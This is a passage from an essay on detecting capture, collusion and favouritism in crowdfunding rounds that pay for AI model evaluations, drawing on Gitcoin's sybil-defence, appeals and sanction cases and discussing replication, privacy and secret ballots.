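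The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 64%, an auditor would need about 210 evaluations of each kind. Roughly ten of each would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in meat research. A single round that funded 11 tests could reveal only very blatant favouritism, so organisers would have to combine results across many rounds. They would also have to compare tests of the same models, though labs replace their models every few months.

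### Refused applications and repeated tests

An auditor needs fewer cases to look for bias in refusals. Suppose a round receives 40 applications. People who do not know the decisions judge that 20 of the proposed tests could embarrass the sponsor and 20 could not. The organisers turned down 12 of the first 20 and five of the others. If the risk of embarrassment had not affected the decisions, a gap at least this large in this direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would justify reading the 17 refusals closely, but it would not prove bias, because tests that could embarrass a lab may also be harder to carry out. The check also misses researchers who never applied because they expected to be refused, and tests that labs blocked after funding. A log of access requests could cover some of the blocked tests.

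Having a second team rerun evaluations can catch mistakes and selective reporting. The organisers could set aside money to rerun a few, chosen at random after the results are in. If they rerun two out of ten, each has a 20% chance of being checked, which may be enough to discourage teams from making up results. The second team needs to use the same model version and settings for the scores to be comparable. OpenAI and Epoch, for example, got very different scores on FrontierMath from different versions of o3.

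A lenient test will pass this check easily, because its questions are just as easy when someone else asks them. To detect leniency, the second team would have to write its own questions about the same risk and compare the failure rates, which costs nearly as much as the original project.

*Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem* suggests paying contributors only when independent parties use their work, instead of relying on detection. A round could hold back a fifth of each grant until an unconnected group had used or reproduced the test. But a lab that wanted a lenient test could arrange for friendly groups to adopt it, and an unwelcome test might go unused for a long time.

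### Privacy, secrecy and evasion

Organisers often have good reasons to withhold the evidence an auditor wants. Gitcoin let only selected stewards see its reviews of GR14 donors, because the files held personal data and might have helped attackers. In the Fileverse case, four items of evidence were available only to stewards who requested them, and the founders asked Gitcoin to make them public.

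A partial solution is to give an independent auditor the full records and publish only totals, but even totals can expose people. If two employees of a lab donated, and the organisers published each project's matching funds with and without donations from that lab's staff, their colleagues could probably work out which projects the two had supported. The organisers could refuse to publish figures for any group of fewer than ten people, but this would also hide small groups that had given large sums.

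Secret ballots create a sharper conflict between detecting capture and preventing bribery. With MACI, the coordinator can read every vote and could recalculate the result without a lab's staff. But publishing that result would reveal how the staff voted as a group, which an employer would need to know before paying them for their votes. A round with secret votes therefore has to skip this audit or keep the findings confidential.

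Organisers also have to decide how much to reveal about the tests. When participants in GG23 asked for more detail about how the sybil defences worked, an organiser replied that Gitcoin limited what it released to stop people from gaming future rounds. Gitcoin's *FDD Workstream Dissolution Details*, which its fraud team wrote while disbanding, takes the stricter view that any decision organisers base on data during a round should be reproducible, using auditable code and a record of the data as it stood at the time.

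Organisers could satisfy both positions by giving the tests and thresholds to an outside auditor before donations open and publishing them once the appeals are over. Nobody could then accuse the organisers of inventing a rule to catch a particular project, and attackers would see the thresholds too late to use them in that round. Attackers could still use them in the next round, so the organisers would have to keep changing the tests.

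### What should follow a finding?

The penalty should depend on how strong the evidence is and whom it implicates. After GR9, Gitcoin (2022) proposed a scale of sanctions, with possible removal from the platform for clear violations of its terms. In borderline cases of collusion, Gitcoin could merge the suspicious small donations into a single account, which would reduce their match without cancelling the donations. In the 11-project round above, treating the 200 employees as one donor who gave $2,000 would cut the eleventh project's match from $95,100 to about $22,800. The organisers would also not have to decide whether anybody had meant to cheat.

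While an appeal is pending, organisers could withhold only the disputed money by immediately paying each project the smaller of its two possible matches, which would reverse Gitcoin's rule from GR9. In the example, they would pay $18,200 to the eleventh project and $10,500 to each of the others, and hold the remaining $76,900. The eleventh project would get that money if the appeal succeeded, and the other ten would share it if the appeal failed. The delay would harm small teams most, so organisers should set a deadline for deciding appeals.

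Gitcoin's records suggest that appeals are worth having. In GR14, its fraud team handled about 42 appeals from projects it had refused. It rejected 22, upheld ten and passed ten to the people who ran other rounds, so it reversed nearly a third of the 32 cases it decided itself. Most of these cases concerned general eligibility, not fraud. Gitcoin also reported 40 disputes raised by community members against projects, but the outcomes it listed (13 projects denied eligibility, three denied matching and 34 left active) add up to 50. A public log with one entry for each case would have prevented the confusion.

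Gitcoin once used an appeal form that accepted four grounds: the reviewer had made an error, the policy had changed, the policy was unclear, or the case was so new that the policy ought to change. If a successful appeal required a new policy, Gitcoin would post it for three days of public debate. But a council within the fraud team heard appeals against the team's own decisions. Gitcoin's *Appeal Process* describes a second stage, marked as work in progress, before an outside, court-like body. A round that handled accusations against AI labs would need that outside stage from the start, with judges chosen by neither the organisers nor the sponsors.

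Two cases from September 2022 show how much can depend on a project's ability to defend itself. Gitcoin let Fileverse stay after Fileverse's founders had stopped work on their product, written four long replies and built software to trace the donations. Later that month, Gitcoin removed MetaMail, an email service, partly because it was one of four projects that had received the same donations from suspected sybils. A MetaMail co-founder wrote on Gitcoin's forum that the team had appealed and received no response. He argued, as Fileverse had, that the project was the victim, and asked Gitcoin to ignore the suspicious donations rather than remove the project. This is only his account, and the evidence against the two projects may have differed. But an accused project shouldn't have to investigate the attackers itself to keep its place.

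Fileverse also suggested letting project owners reject matching funds for donations they found suspicious. This would let honest owners help, but a rejection would be weak evidence that an owner was honest. As Gitcoin had argued in the same dispute, a guilty owner might report a few obvious fakes and keep the rest.

When the process is over, the organisers should publish a notice explaining what happened, how much money it moved and how confident they are. In GG23, Gitcoin allowed a week for objections before payment, but it dealt with some violations in private, so other participants could not learn what those projects had done or whether the penalty was fair. For an evaluation round, the notice should separate what the organisers know about the donors from what they know about the lab, since 200 of the lab's employees may have given without anyone asking them to. If the evaluation results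 are already out, the notice should appear alongside them, where a hospital or regulator relying on the evaluation would see it.
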